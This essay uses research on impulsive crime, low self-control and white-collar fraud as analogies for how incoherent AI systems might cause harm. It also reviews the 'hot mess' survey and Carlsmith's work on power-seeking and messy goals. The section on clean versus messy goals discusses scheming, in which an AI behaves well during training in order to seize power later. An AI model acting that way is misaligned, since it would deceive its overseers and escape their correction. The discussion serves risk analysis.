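# Impulsive wrongdoing and organizations with conflicting aims as comparisons for harmful AI without coherent goals

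## What does it mean to do harm without a coherent goal?

Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. In the best-known version, the system pursues that goal steadily and with superhuman skill, gathering money, computing power and influence because these help with almost any goal. Some AI researchers doubt that real systems will fail this way. They expect failures that serve no particular goal, or that serve one goal now and a different one an hour later. If they are right, would such a system be safer, or dangerous in another way?

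People and organizations offer some evidence about harm done without a coherent goal. People commit serious violence on impulse, against their own interests and sometimes against plans they made that morning. Companies and governments do great damage while their departments pursue conflicting aims. Criminologists and organizational researchers have studied both, mostly without considering AI. Using their findings requires distinguishing "impulsive", "unplanned" and "incoherent", which mean different things but are often used interchangeably.

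### Coherence and planning

A person, organization or machine is a coherent agent if one stable set of aims describes its choices well over time and across situations. An incoherent agent makes choices that undercut one another.

Philosophers and economists have a precise test for one way people can undercut themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Alex, who prefers computer A to computer B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar each time he trades for a computer he prefers. He starts with C and 100 dollars. After trading for B, then A, then C, he has the same computer and 97 dollars, even though he preferred what he was getting in every trade. Anyone who keeps offering these trades can keep taking his money, which makes Alex a "money pump".

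Planning is separate from having a coherent goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts a system as planning if it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on a model of the world. His main example is working out how to get from New York to San Francisco and then going, while pulling a hand off a hot stove does not count. The definition does not require the objectives to be simple or to stay the same across circumstances, and the system need not plan all the time.

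A planful agent prepares its acts in advance and adapts them to obstacles, but it can still be inconsistent. For example, a man may carefully prepare a burglary in March and spend April trying to make it up to the victim. An impulsive act, by contrast, involves little or no preparation and is a response to the immediate situation.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

The most familiar kind of incoherence is inconsistency over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a worker who sincerely plans to save for retirement but, each time a payment falls due, prefers one more small indulgence first. As a result, she never saves, even though she never gives up the plan.

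Other agents behave consistently from day to day but differently in different settings. Someone may be scrupulous at work and violent at home for thirty years. In the forum post *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod argued that all real minds are somewhat like this. On this view, a value is an influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts. Neither humans nor other animals behave as if they were maximizing one fixed utility function, which gives every possible state of the world a single score. DragonGod called the argument low-confidence speculation. One reader replied that an agent built from such influences can still be goal-directed, and can resolve the conflicts it cares about, without ever becoming a maximizer of one score.

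A group can be inconsistent even when each of its members is consistent. Three committee members can each rank three proposals consistently, while their majority votes favor A over B, B over C, and C over A. The committee then has Alex's problem. Conversely, Carlsmith imagined an automated chief executive that pursues the company's long-term earnings even though none of its component programs does. One program generates plans, another predicts their earnings, a third predicts whether human judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks them into tasks.

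An agent's inconsistency between tries shows up only when it repeats a task from the same starting point. People rarely do this, because they remember the last attempt, but AI models do it constantly. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures this inconsistency as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error on a task that comes from variation between tries. A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistake every time, and a score of 1 means its errors have no consistent direction.

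### Impulsive people who never change their minds

Impulsiveness is not a form of incoherence. Suppose Ruth and Sam are each considering an act that brings a gain worth 10 at once and a loss of 15 the next day.

Ruth values anything in the future at half its worth, however far off it is. On the day before, both the gain and the cost are in the future, so she halves both, compares 5 with 7.5, and refuses. When the moment arrives, the gain is immediate but the cost is still in the future, so she compares 10 with 7.5 and goes ahead. Her preference has reversed, although she has learned nothing new and the stakes haven't changed.

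Sam values a thing half as much for each day it is delayed. The day before the choice, the gain of 10 is worth 5 to him and the cost of 15, which comes a day after the gain, counts as 3.75, so he accepts. When the moment arrives, he compares 10 with 7.5 and accepts again. He is entirely consistent, because the gain outweighs the cost by 4 to 3 however far ahead he considers them. He is also as impulsive as Ruth, since a larger cost the next day doesn't stop him.

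A witness to the act could not tell Ruth and Sam apart. The day before, though, Ruth would agree to a locked door or let a friend take her car keys, while Sam would see no reason to. Sam's consistency does not make him safer, and he is much harder to deter with a delayed penalty. If the penalty came a week after the act, anything above 20 would stop Ruth, but 1,200 would not stop Sam.

Economists call Sam's pattern exponential discounting. Ruth's is a simplified form of hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. In *Hyperbolic Time Discounting, Offender Time Preferences and Deterrence*, Loughran, Paternoster and Weiss (2012) gave 478 university students a drunk-driving scenario and varied when the gains and losses would occur, using five points between "tonight" and ten years away. The answers fitted the hyperbolic pattern,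 which suggests that Ruth's type is more common. But the scenario was hypothetical, and people who actually offend may differ from these students.

Ruth and Sam consider the future, but some people act without doing so. *Time and Punishment* (Nagin and Pogarsky, 2004) distinguishes discounting, which means giving the future little weight, from poor impulse control, which means failing to consider it. The study used survey data on 6,504 American adolescents who reported their own offenses. Discounting predicted property crime better than poor impulse control did, but only poor impulse control predicted violence. Teenagers' self-reports provide little evidence about the most serious offenders, and a correlation does not establish a cause, but these results make it harder to explain all unplanned harm with a single trait. Criminology's best-known candidate for such a trait is low self-control,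 a lasting tendency to take immediate gains and neglect later consequences.

### The "hot mess" survey

Much of the comparison between AI and erratic people or muddled organizations comes from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", that coherence tends to fall as intelligence rises. There was no accepted measure of either quality, so he asked people to judge both.

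Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 acquaintances with research backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both, one of whom took two roles. Four people listed a total of 60 entries, covering machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as corporations and governments. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. As Hägele and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, later restated the instructions, the coherence group had to judge how well an entity's behavior could be explained as an attempt to optimize a single fixed utility function, and how far it was "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". The raters did not know the hypothesis, each judged only one quality, and each received the list in random order.

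Within each category (living creatures, organizations and AI models), the more intelligent one group ranked an entry, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. The raters also judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that failures of advanced AI would more likely resemble industrial accidents than a single-minded bid for control. He added that incoherence should surprise people less, because it would be visible at every stage of development.

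He called the survey a pilot, and it has two weaknesses. The raters broadly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence differently. The list of organizations is also a problem because people think of notable institutions, and an institution can become notable for either its intelligence or its coherence. Among notable institutions, the two qualities would then tend to be negatively correlated even if they were unrelated among institutions in general.

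The main objection from AI safety researchers is that the rankings, even if correct, have little to do with danger. The raters seem to have taken coherence to mean something like ease of description. An oak tree is easier to describe than a rat, but it would not pull a lever to release water in a drought. The raters placed humans among the least coherent living things, yet humans build roads and helicopters, which no other animal comes close to doing. They also rated the US Congress as one of the least coherent organizations, but few people would think it harmless if it could bring about whatever it voted for.

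Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this. He suggested that an agent's effective ability is roughly its intelligence multiplied by the fraction of that intelligence it applies coherently. If intelligence triples while the coherent fraction halves, effective ability still rises by half. Critics added that developers train for effective ability and customers pay for it, so a system too incoherent to finish its work would soon lose out to one that could. The survey is decent evidence about how scientists describe complicated things, but very weak evidence about how much damage those things can do.

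### Messy and clean goals

Carlsmith's *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, part of a longer report on AI systems that might fake good behavior during training, gives a better description of the middle ground. In a cleanly goal-directed system, one could separate a "goal slot" from a "goal-pursuing engine", which holds the model of the world and the ability to reason about means and ends. The same engine could pursue a different goal if the one in the slot were replaced. In a messy system, behavior is directed by a mix of habits, impulses, desires and rules of thumb that particular situations trigger, and there is no clear line between the system's goals and its beliefs or skills.

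He treats coherence as a spectrum and suspects that humans sit somewhere in the middle. A person can usually reason their way to a decent first attempt at an unfamiliar task. The same person may walk past a cookie jar and reach in without thinking, having wanted nothing a moment earlier. Incoherence isn't always a defect. A bond trader with well-trained instincts will often beat one who reasons out every trade, though those instincts may fail in another market.

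Messiness in this sense does not remove the worry about AI systems that seek power, and Carlsmith offers humans as evidence. It may matter for scheming, in which a system behaves well during training only to gain power afterwards. Such a system has to be ready to drop its good behavior when the time comes, which plausibly takes a cleaner separation of goals from habits than most useful work does. Carlsmith compares two workers on a factory farm, an animal lover who wants the wages for charity and a man who simply enjoys the job. The animal lover will probably do the job worse, because compassion affects how people work as well as what they aim for. Carlsmith does not press the point very far, and spies do manage to work for governments they despise.

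### Counting the harm

A comparison of such different agents needs a common measure, and the simplest has three factors:

harm = number of acts × chance that each succeeds × loss from each success

Security analysts use similar measures. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005) advised the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. A common formula multiplies the probability of an attack by its chance of success and by the loss if it succeeds.

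To illustrate the measure, suppose an impulsive agent makes many small attempts at harm and an agent that plans ahead makes two large ones, and then somebody puts up a barrier.

| Agent | Attempts | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive, no barrier | 50 | 40% | 1 | 20 |
| Planful, no barrier | 2 | 80% | 15 | 24 |
| Impulsive, with barrier | 50 | 10% | 1 | 5 |
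| Planful, with barrier | 2 | 70% | 15 | 21 |

Without the barrier, the two agents' harm totals are close. The barrier removes three quarters of the impulsive agent's harm but only an eighth of the planful agent's, because the planful agent looks for another way in. If the planful agent had not adapted, and its chance of success had also dropped to a quarter of what it was, its total would have been 6 instead of 21.

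The two agents' total losses also differ in how much they vary. Fifty small attempts will nearly always add up to something near 20. If the planful agent's two attempts are independent, then without the barrier they produce a loss of 30 in 64% of cases, 15 in 32%, and nothing in 4%. For a society that can absorb many small losses but not one very large one, this difference matters more than the gap between 20 and 24. The ranking of the totals also depends on the number of attempts. With 70, the impulsive agent's expected total would be 28, which exceeds the planful agent's 24. Data would be needed to determine which figures resemble real offenders, organizations and AI systems.

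The formula has a known flaw in how it handles planning. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) pointed out that the factors are correlated and that intelligent opponents, unlike a nuclear leak, adapt to whatever the defender does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Carlsmith made the same distinction between passive damage, which may be terrible but does not resist the people cleaning it up, and damage from an agent that works against them. He thought that a system with no drive to gain or keep power could still do a lot of harm, but that the harm would more easily be limited to what its existing power allowed.

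In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) examined how an attacker's ability to adapt affects risk calculations. An attacker who waits for good odds strikes less often but succeeds more often, so analysts cannot set the number of attempts and the chance of success separately. In their longer example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can guard one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or split the budget and cut them to 200,000 at each target.

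B looks like the better choice for the attacker, so under the formula, the defender should spend the whole budget on guarding B. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. Four times in ten it wouldn't, and the attacker turns to A. Guarding only B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

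## How much harm do impulsive offenders do?

Criminologists know more about how often people offend than about how much damage each offense does. Their best-known explanation for frequent offending is a single trait, low self-control. More than thirty years of tests have shown fairly clearly how well this trait predicts offending, but less clearly how much offending it explains.

### Low self-control and opportunity

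In *A General Theory of Crime*, the criminologists Gottfredson and Hirschi (1990) argued that the essential element of criminality is a lack of self-control. They described six parts of this trait: impulsiveness, a preference for simple tasks, a taste for risk, a preference for physical over mental activity, self-centeredness and a quick temper. In their view, self-control depends largely on how parents raise a child in the first ten years. They also argued that everyone may gain self-control while growing up, but children who have less of it than their peers by the age of about eight to ten will still have less than their peers as adults.

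Low self-control leads to crime only where there is a chance to commit one. In *Testing the core empirical implications of Gottfredson and Hirschi's general theory*, Grasmick, Tittle and colleagues (1993) tested whether the two interact, so that low self-control matters more where opportunities are more common. Suppose one person takes 1% of the chances to steal and another takes 10%. If each has 10 chances a year, they will average 0.1 and 1 thefts, a gap of 0.9. If each has 100, the gap is 9.

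Opportunity is also why Gottfredson and Hirschi expected offenders not to specialize. Most crimes take little skill and bring an immediate reward, so someone who seeks immediate gains will commit whichever crimes the situation allows, perhaps taking an unlocked car one day and getting into a fight another. The same tendency should show up in smoking, heavy drinking, accidents and trouble at school.

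On this theory, someone whose police record mixes theft, assault and drunk driving has a very stable disposition, even though the record suggests no stable aims. He is much like Sam, the consistent discounter, whose choices vary only because his opportunities do. He would very likely offend again, though nobody could say which offense he would commit next.

### How strong is the link?

*Empirical Status of Gottfredson and Hirschi's General Theory of Crime* (Pratt and Cullen, 2000), the first large test of the theory, was a meta-analysis of 21 studies covering 49,727 people. It found a correlation above 0.20 between low self-control and crime, which placed low self-control among the strongest known correlates of crime. The correlation held across different measures and different kinds of people. Two results fit the theory less well. The correlation was weaker in longitudinal studies, which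 measure self-control first and misconduct later. Factors from social learning theory, which holds that people learn crime from those around them, also still helped to predict offending after controlling for self-control.

Vazsonyi, Mikuška and Kelley (2017), in *It's Time*, repeated the analysis with 99 studies published between 2000 and 2010. The average correlation between low self-control and deviance was 0.415 in cross-sectional studies, which measure both at the same time, and 0.345 in longitudinal studies, which measured them about six years apart on average. By the team's preferred method, the difference could be due to chance.

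If we picked two people at random and guessed that the one with less self-control had misbehaved more, we would be right half the time if the correlation were zero. We would be right about 56% of the time at a correlation of 0.20, about 61% at 0.345, and about 64% at 0.415. These figures assume that self-control and offending both follow a bell curve, which offending does not really do. The link is strong by the standards of research on crime, but it is a poor way to pick out individuals.

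Part of the rise since 2000 may also come from the upward adjustment that Vazsonyi and colleagues made to each correlation to allow for imprecise questionnaires. When studies reported no reliability figures, they assumed some. With those assumed figures, an adjusted correlation of 0.415 corresponds to a raw correlation of only about 0.29.

The bigger limitation for judging harm is that these studies counted academic cheating and online piracy as "deviance", along with assault and theft. The link was strongest for physical violence and for general measures of deviance, and weakest for substance use and for dishonesty at school or work. Results also varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so the average is only a rough guide to any particular group.

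### The Dunedin children

Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have followed 1,037 children born in 1972 and 1973 into middle age, and very few have dropped out. Between the ages of three and eleven, parents, teachers, trained observers and the children themselves rated the children's self-control, including restlessness, giving up easily and acting before thinking. *A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Caspi and colleagues, 2011) found that children with lower scores were more likely to have a criminal conviction by age 32, after accounting for IQ and social class.

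*Comments on "Crime and the Family"* (Moffitt and Ross, 2011) reports that 43% of the fifth of children with the least self-control had a conviction by age 32, compared with 13% of the fifth with the most and 24% of the whole cohort. So only a little over a third of the people with convictions came from the lowest fifth, and most of the children in the lowest fifth had no conviction by 32.

Children whose self-control improved did better than their early scores predicted, so the trait is less fixed than a strict reading of Gottfredson and Hirschi implies.

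To test whether family background explained these results, the same researchers compared the twins in 504 same-sex fraternal pairs in Britain. The twin with less self-control at five was more likely at twelve to have started smoking, to be doing badly at school and to be behaving antisocially. Since the twins grew up in the same home, shared family circumstances cannot explain the difference. Genes still might, because fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. The Dunedin study's leaders accept that a correlational design rules out definitive statements about causes (Poulton, Moffitt and Silva, 2015, *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*).

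*Childhood forecasting of a small segment of the population* (Caspi, Houts and colleagues, 2016) reports 2,141 criminal convictions among 940 cohort members by the age of 38. One fifth of the members accounted for 97% of the convictions.

That figure is less surprising given that most people have no convictions. Even if the 24% with a record at age 32 had all had the same number of convictions, a fifth of the cohort would still have accounted for more than 80% of the total. The average for the high-conviction fifth, about 11 convictions each, is more informative, and these people presumably committed many more offenses than they were convicted of.

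Caspi and colleagues also found that 22% of the cohort were in the highest fifth in at least three of eight areas, such as welfare, hospital stays, smoking and crime. This group had 81% of the convictions. Low self-control had a moderate effect: a child one standard deviation lower in self-control was 35% more likely to end up in the high-conviction fifth, or 26% after accounting for poverty, maltreatment and IQ. The data therefore don't show that a small group of impulsive people commits nearly all crime.

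Convictions are also a biased sample of crimes. A person who acts without preparation is probably easier to catch, so court records may exaggerate the share of crime that impulsive people commit. The number of convictions also doesn't show how much harm was done, because shoplifting and manslaughter each count as one conviction.

### Is the theory circular?

In 1991 the criminologist Ronald Akers objected that Gottfredson and Hirschi's theory was a tautology. If "low self-control" is just a name for the tendency to commit crimes, it cannot explain why people commit them. Gottfredson and Hirschi preferred to measure self-control through behavior, which made their theory more vulnerable to this objection. A researcher who treats fighting as a sign of low self-control learns nothing by finding that people with low self-control get into fights.

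Asking about attitudes avoids some of the problem. Grasmick and colleagues wrote the questionnaire that most later researchers have used to do this, and Pratt and Cullen found that low self-control remained an important predictor with either kind of measure. But attitude questions can overlap with the outcome too. In *Self-control in criminology*, Levander and Torstensson Levander (2024) analyzed how 411 eighteen-year-olds in Malmö, Sweden, answered the Grasmick questionnaire and other questions about self-regulation. The answers fell into four clusters, two that resembled the symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and two about aggression. If the outcome is violence, much of the predictive power may come from the aggression questions.

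Measuring children before they are old enough to have a criminal record seems a better answer, and is the Dunedin study's great advantage. But many of its ratings came from a general checklist of childhood behavior problems. In *Childhood self-control and adult outcomes*, Fergusson, Boden and Horwood built a near copy of the measure for a cohort of 1,265 children born in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 1977. Its items included "fights" and "quick to fly off handle".

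The basic Dunedin result held, with 46% of the lowest fifth in self-control reporting an arrest or conviction by age 30, against 8% of the highest fifth. The team then compared self-control with a separate scale of conduct problems, meaning aggressive, defiant and antisocial behavior, after removing the questions the two scales shared. The correlation was still −0.76, so mostly the same children scored low on self-control and high on conduct problems. After the team controlled for conduct problems, sex, IQ and family background, self-control no longer clearly predicted property crime or arrest.

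Self-control still predicted violence. In the final model, a child whose self-control was one standard deviation higher had about 30% lower odds of committing ten or more violent offenses between ages 17 and 30.

Controlling for childhood conduct may be too severe a test. If poor self-control at four causes bad conduct at eight, which leads to crime at twenty, then holding conduct constant removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Fergusson and colleagues acknowledged this possibility. They also acknowledged that low self-control might be merely one symptom of a wider behavior problem, and they had no way to decide between the two explanations.

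The circularity objection is weak against using impulsiveness to predict who will do harm, because a teacher who rated a six-year-old in 1983 could not have been influenced by court records from 2003. The objection is much stronger against the claim that impulsiveness causes the harm. The evidence for that claim is reasonable for violence but weak for theft, which fits what Nagin and Pogarsky found about poor impulse control.

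In the Christchurch data, the fifth of people with the lowest self-control included about 43% of those who reported ten or more violent offenses, and the lowest two fifths included about two thirds.

### How much serious violence is unplanned?

Self-control theory is about people, and even a person with plenty of self-control can lose his temper once. To find out how much serious harm is unplanned, we have to look at individual acts.

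Over half of the 113 robbers Floyd Feeney interviewed in California reported no planning, even though a robber has to choose a victim and get away. Such interviews underrepresent careful robbers, who are less likely to be caught. Some robbers may also play down their planning, because a sudden impulse sounds less blameworthy.

The economist Jens Ludwig, who directs the University of Chicago Crime Lab, makes a broader claim about shootings in his book *Unforgiving Places* (2025). In the Social Science Bites interview *Jens Ludwig on American Gun Violence* (2025), he said that most violent crimes are assaults that grow out of arguments, and that in the United States these tend to end in tragedy because someone has a gun. He draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between slow, deliberate thinking and fast, automatic thinking, and believes that people in a furious argument are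 mostly using the fast kind.

Ludwig's main historical evidence comes from Chicago. On a University of Chicago podcast, he said that the legal scholar Franklin Zimring went through the police files on the city's 1967 homicides and found that about 80% of the shootings stemmed from arguments. Ludwig says he has checked recent data and the pattern still holds. He says robberies and gang wars over drug territory account for only small shares.

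Gottfredson and Hirschi attribute impulsive offending to traits of the offender, while Ludwig thinks that nearly anyone can lose control in a bad enough situation. He gives the example of a morning when a neighbor's loose dog charged at his dog, and he screamed obscenities at the neighbor while his senior staff listened on the phone.

Ludwig's better evidence comes from two adjoining Chicago neighborhoods, Greater Grand Crossing and South Shore. They have similar poverty rates, the same police and the same gun laws, but Greater Grand Crossing has twice as many shootings per person. He attributes the difference to more sources of stress there and fewer passers-by to step in. One pair of neighborhoods can't settle the matter, and the two accounts are compatible. The Dunedin results show large differences between people, and Gottfredson and Hirschi always gave opportunity a role.

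### What counts as an argument?

The 80% figure describes motives, which are a poor guide to whether an offender prepared. Most of Feeney's robbers planned nothing, even though robbery is usually associated with profit. Conversely, a man who loses an argument on Tuesday and goes looking for the winner on Friday is acting out of rage, but he has had three days to prepare. Ludwig includes revenge for earlier arguments in his account, so the share of shootings that happen on the spur of the moment must be lower than the share that stem from arguments, though it is hard to say how much lower.

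Carrying a gun is also a kind of preparation, even for someone who isn't planning a fight. Interviewing Ludwig in *Rethinking Gun Violence*, Jon Levy suggested that a person who often hears gunfire may carry a gun for protection and then be more likely to react impulsively when threatened. If he shoots someone, the shooting is still impulsive, but it depended on the earlier decision to carry the gun, which he may have made calmly at home.

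Ludwig himself raised a further complication with Levy. Where nobody will step in to help, a boy who hands over his lunch money today can expect to lose his jacket tomorrow. He learns to hit back harder than the provocation deserves so others will leave him alone. Each reaction is quick and unreflective, but the habit serves a consistent purpose. Carlsmith's bond trader, who trades well on instinct, is a nonviolent example of the same pattern. So some violence that looks incoherent when each fight is considered separately may be fairly coherent over a year.

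Some killings have no known motive, which makes the share that began as arguments uncertain. Suppose police establish a motive in 60 of every 100 killings, and 48 of those 60 (80%) began as arguments. Anywhere from none to all of the other 40 could also have been arguments, so the true share lies between 48% and 88%. It may be nearer the lower end, because police can explain a brawl in front of witnesses more easily than a body found in an alley. At the lower end, if a third of the 48 were revenge on a later day, 32 of the 100 killings would be unplanned.

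### Total harm

Ludwig told Social Science Bites that the US murder rate has moved between five and ten per 100,000 people over recent decades. At five, a country of 330 million has about 16,500 murders a year. If 32% of those were unplanned, which is a deliberately low count, more than 5,000 people a year would die in murders that had no common aim.

How much harm an impulsive attacker does depends heavily on the weapons within reach. According to Ludwig, the United States and the United Kingdom differ much less in burglary, robbery and assault than in murder, and their rates of killing without firearms are fairly close. Guns account for most of the gap in murder rates. Other differences between the two countries may contribute, but the comparison suggests that similar levels of anger can lead to very different amounts of harm.

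In the earlier table, the impulsive agent succeeded 20 times when there was no barrier, causing a loss of 1 each time. Suppose a gun is within reach in two of those 20 cases and raises the loss in each to 15. The total rises from 20 to 48, twice the planful agent's 24, although the impulsive agent is no more determined or skillful than before. Leaving guns within easy reach would add less to the planful agent's total, because an agent that plans ahead would have found a weapon anyway.

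## Do people who plan do worse harm?

Whether planned or unplanned violence does more harm can depend on whether we compare the average act, the worst acts or the total. The hijackers of September 11, 2001 killed 2,977 people after years of preparation, far more than have died in any bar fight. But even on the low estimate of about 5,000 a year, unplanned murders in the United States kill that many people in about seven months. Researchers know a fair amount about which acts people plan, but much less about whether the planned ones turn out worse.

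### Reactive and instrumental violence

Psychologists have traditionally divided violence into two kinds. Reactive violence is an angry response to a provocation or threat, meant to hurt the other person. Instrumental violence is a means to something else, such as money or control of a street corner. The division is based on motive rather than planning, though we tend to picture anger as sudden and greed as calculating.

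Bushman and Anderson (2001), in *Is It Time to Pull the Plug on the Hostile Versus Instrumental Aggression Dichotomy?*, argued that the distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression was no longer useful for humans, though it had helped early theories and still fits other animals fairly well. One of their objections was that it confuses people's motives for attacking with how much they think beforehand. Robbers often plan nothing, and angry people sometimes wait days for revenge.

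Bushman and Anderson also objected that many attacks have several motives. Someone who shoots a rival over an insult may want him to suffer and also want the neighborhood to hear about it. They preferred models based on learned patterns of thought, which can allow for mixed motives and for responses that have become automatic with practice. If they are right, even a solid finding that instrumental violence does more damage would not show that planning does.

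### Cold-blooded killings by impulsive people

The best-known study to apply the division to homicide is *In Cold Blood* (2002), by the psychologists Michael Woodworth and Stephen Porter. They examined killings committed by 125 prisoners in Canada and asked whether psychopathic offenders kill differently from others. Psychopathy combines a lack of empathy and remorse with an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Assessors usually measure it with a checklist scored from 0 to 40, and the customary threshold is 30.

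Coders read the official accounts of each killing and rated it purely reactive, mainly reactive, mainly instrumental or purely instrumental. A killing for insurance money would be purely instrumental, and a killing in a sudden fight would be purely reactive. The two middle categories partly address the objection about mixed motives. Using official accounts also helps, because killers describing their own crimes tend to exaggerate how much they were reacting to someone else.

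Woodworth and Porter found that 93.3% of the psychopathic offenders' killings were mainly or purely instrumental, compared with 48.4% of the other offenders' killings. This is surprising because impulsiveness is one of the traits on the psychopathy checklist. The researchers suggested that psychopathic people may be selectively impulsive, acting on a whim when little is at stake and holding back when the consequences could be serious. Alternatively, some of these killings may have been instrumental without much planning, as when a robber shoots a shopkeeper who unexpectedly resists.

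Either way, the study does not show that the psychopathic offenders did more harm per act, since all the cases were homicides, and it covers only convicted killers. It does count against the idea that someone who behaves erratically from day to day cannot prepare a serious crime.

### Fraud and corporate crime

Some crimes take months or years of work. A fraudster who invents investment returns has to keep the false statements consistent, pay clients who withdraw money, and find new clients whose money can replace it. When Bernard Madoff's scheme collapsed in 2008, his clients believed they had nearly $65 billion with him. Most of that was profit he had made up. The cash they lost was closer to $20 billion, which is still far more than any burglar has ever taken.

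More ordinary frauds are also large compared with street crime. Blickle, Schlegel and colleagues (2006), in *Some Personality Correlates of Business White-Collar Crime*, surveyed 76 German prisoners who had held senior positions in business and were serving sentences for crimes such as embezzlement, bribery and tax evasion. The prisoners had caused an average of $1,888,842 in financial damage each. The FBI put the average loss from a robbery reported in the United States in 2019 at about $1,800, so the average prisoner in the survey did as much financial damage as roughly a thousand robberies.

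That comparison is imperfect because the German figure is per offender and may cover many separate acts, while a robbery can also injure or terrify its victim. A few very large frauds could also account for much of the average. If one of the 76 offenders had caused $100 million of damage, the other 75 would have averaged about $580,000. Still, the gap is so wide that adjusting for these problems is unlikely to close it.

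The need for sustained effort might suggest that people who commit such crimes are more self-controlled than other offenders. Gottfredson and Hirschi meant their theory to cover white-collar crime, but Schoepfer, Piquero and Langton (2013) noted in *Low self-control versus the desire-for-control* that the few tests of this had mixed results. In *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime*, Simpson and Piquero (2002) asked managers and trainee managers how willing they would be to commit corporate offenses, which were described to them with varying details. Low self-control, measured by past behavior, was unrelated to their stated willingness.

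Circumstances at work made more difference. The managers were more willing to offend when a supervisor ordered it, or when it would bring in money or improve the firm's position against competitors. They were less willing when the firm had a working compliance program or when they thought the act highly immoral. These were survey answers, and people may behave differently when a boss actually gives the order.

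Blickle and colleagues found that their prisoners scored higher than 150 working managers on conscientiousness, a personality trait that includes orderliness, self-discipline and a sense of duty. But the prisoners scored lower on behavioral self-control, which the researchers measured with four stories that offered a chance to cheat. It seems that someone can be diligent about work and still give in to a dishonest opportunity.

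Both differences were modest. If conscientiousness scores follow a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen prisoner would outscore a randomly chosen manager about 60% of the time. The difference in self-control became clear only after the researchers adjusted for gender and for people's tendency to give answers that made them look good. That tendency was stronger among the prisoners, perhaps because some hoped for early release. Only 111 of the 303 prisoners approached returned the questionnaire, and 35 of those did not fit the study's definition of a high-level white-collar criminal.

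Other studies disagree about conscientiousness. *An Investigation of Big Five Personality and Propensity to Commit White-Collar Crime* surveyed 357 accounting students in Australia and found that the less conscientious ones were more inclined to white-collar crime. In *The psychology of the corrupt*, Nee, Button and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 white-collar offenders and found that impulsiveness and sensation seeking were prominent among them. But the students had not yet had the chance to run a company's accounts, and 17 people is a very small sample.

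Part of the disagreement may come from confusing the decision to offend with the position that makes the offense so harmful. Blickle and colleagues suggest that people need above-average conscientiousness to reach executive jobs. An executive can then sign a false contract in a minute and lose other people millions. The damage depends on years of diligent work, hardly any of which went into planning a crime.

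Nobody has a reliable total for losses from white-collar crime. Published estimates for the United States run from $56 billion to $1.7 trillion a year. There is a strong case that sustained dishonesty can cause very large losses, but a weaker one that it causes more harm overall than impulsive crime. That comparison would also require some way to weigh lost savings against deaths.

### Organized crime and mass attacks

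In organized crime, the group may plan while its members act on impulse. A group that smuggles drugs across several borders needs suppliers, drivers, bribes and a schedule, but one of its members may kill someone over a remark in a bar. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime attributed up to 19% of the world's homicides in 2017 to organized crime. This figure suggests that organized groups do a great deal of harm, but it doesn't measure how much of that harm they plan.

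Mass attacks seem a better test, because the number of victims varies widely. Planning is common among the attackers. In a 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters, about three quarters of those whose planning time investigators could establish had planned for a week or more. We can't tell from this whether those who planned longer killed more people, and there is very little direct evidence on the question.

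Even a clear correlation between planning and harm would be hard to interpret, because longer planning gives other people more time to discover the plan. Suppose 100 people plan attacks for months and 100 others plan for a day. Police stop 60 of the long planners and 10 of the short planners. The remaining long planners kill 10 people each, and the remaining short planners kill 4 each. The long planners' completed attacks are two and a half times as deadly, but the long planners as a group kill only about 11% more people (400 compared with 360).

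An attacker can also kill many people with very little preparation. In March 1990, Julio González argued with his former girlfriend at the Happy Land social club in the Bronx, New York, and a bouncer threw him out. He bought a dollar's worth of gasoline, came back and set fire to the entrance. The fire killed 87 people. He needed so little preparation because the building was so dangerous. It had no sprinklers and too few usable exits, and the city had already ordered the club to close.

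The September 11 hijackers needed trained pilots, money, visas and four teams acting on the same morning, which a fit of anger could not have supplied. So the largest deliberate harms seem to require planning when the attacker has to assemble the means, and much less of it when the means are already there.

### Blame and harm

Legislators have often treated a planned killing as worse than an unplanned one. In 1794 Pennsylvania divided murder into two degrees to limit the death penalty, and put premeditated killings in the first. More than half the American states still use some form of the premeditation test. Mannheimer's *Not the Crime but the Cover-Up* (2011) counts 26, and Ferzan's *Plotting Premeditation's Demise* (2012) counts 29.

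The English lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen thought premeditation was a poor test of wickedness. In *Report of the Capital Punishment Commission*, a magazine essay from the 1860s, he gave the example of a man who kills to carry out a robbery. The killer may have no grudge against his victim and no settled intention to kill, yet his guilt is plainly of the worst kind.

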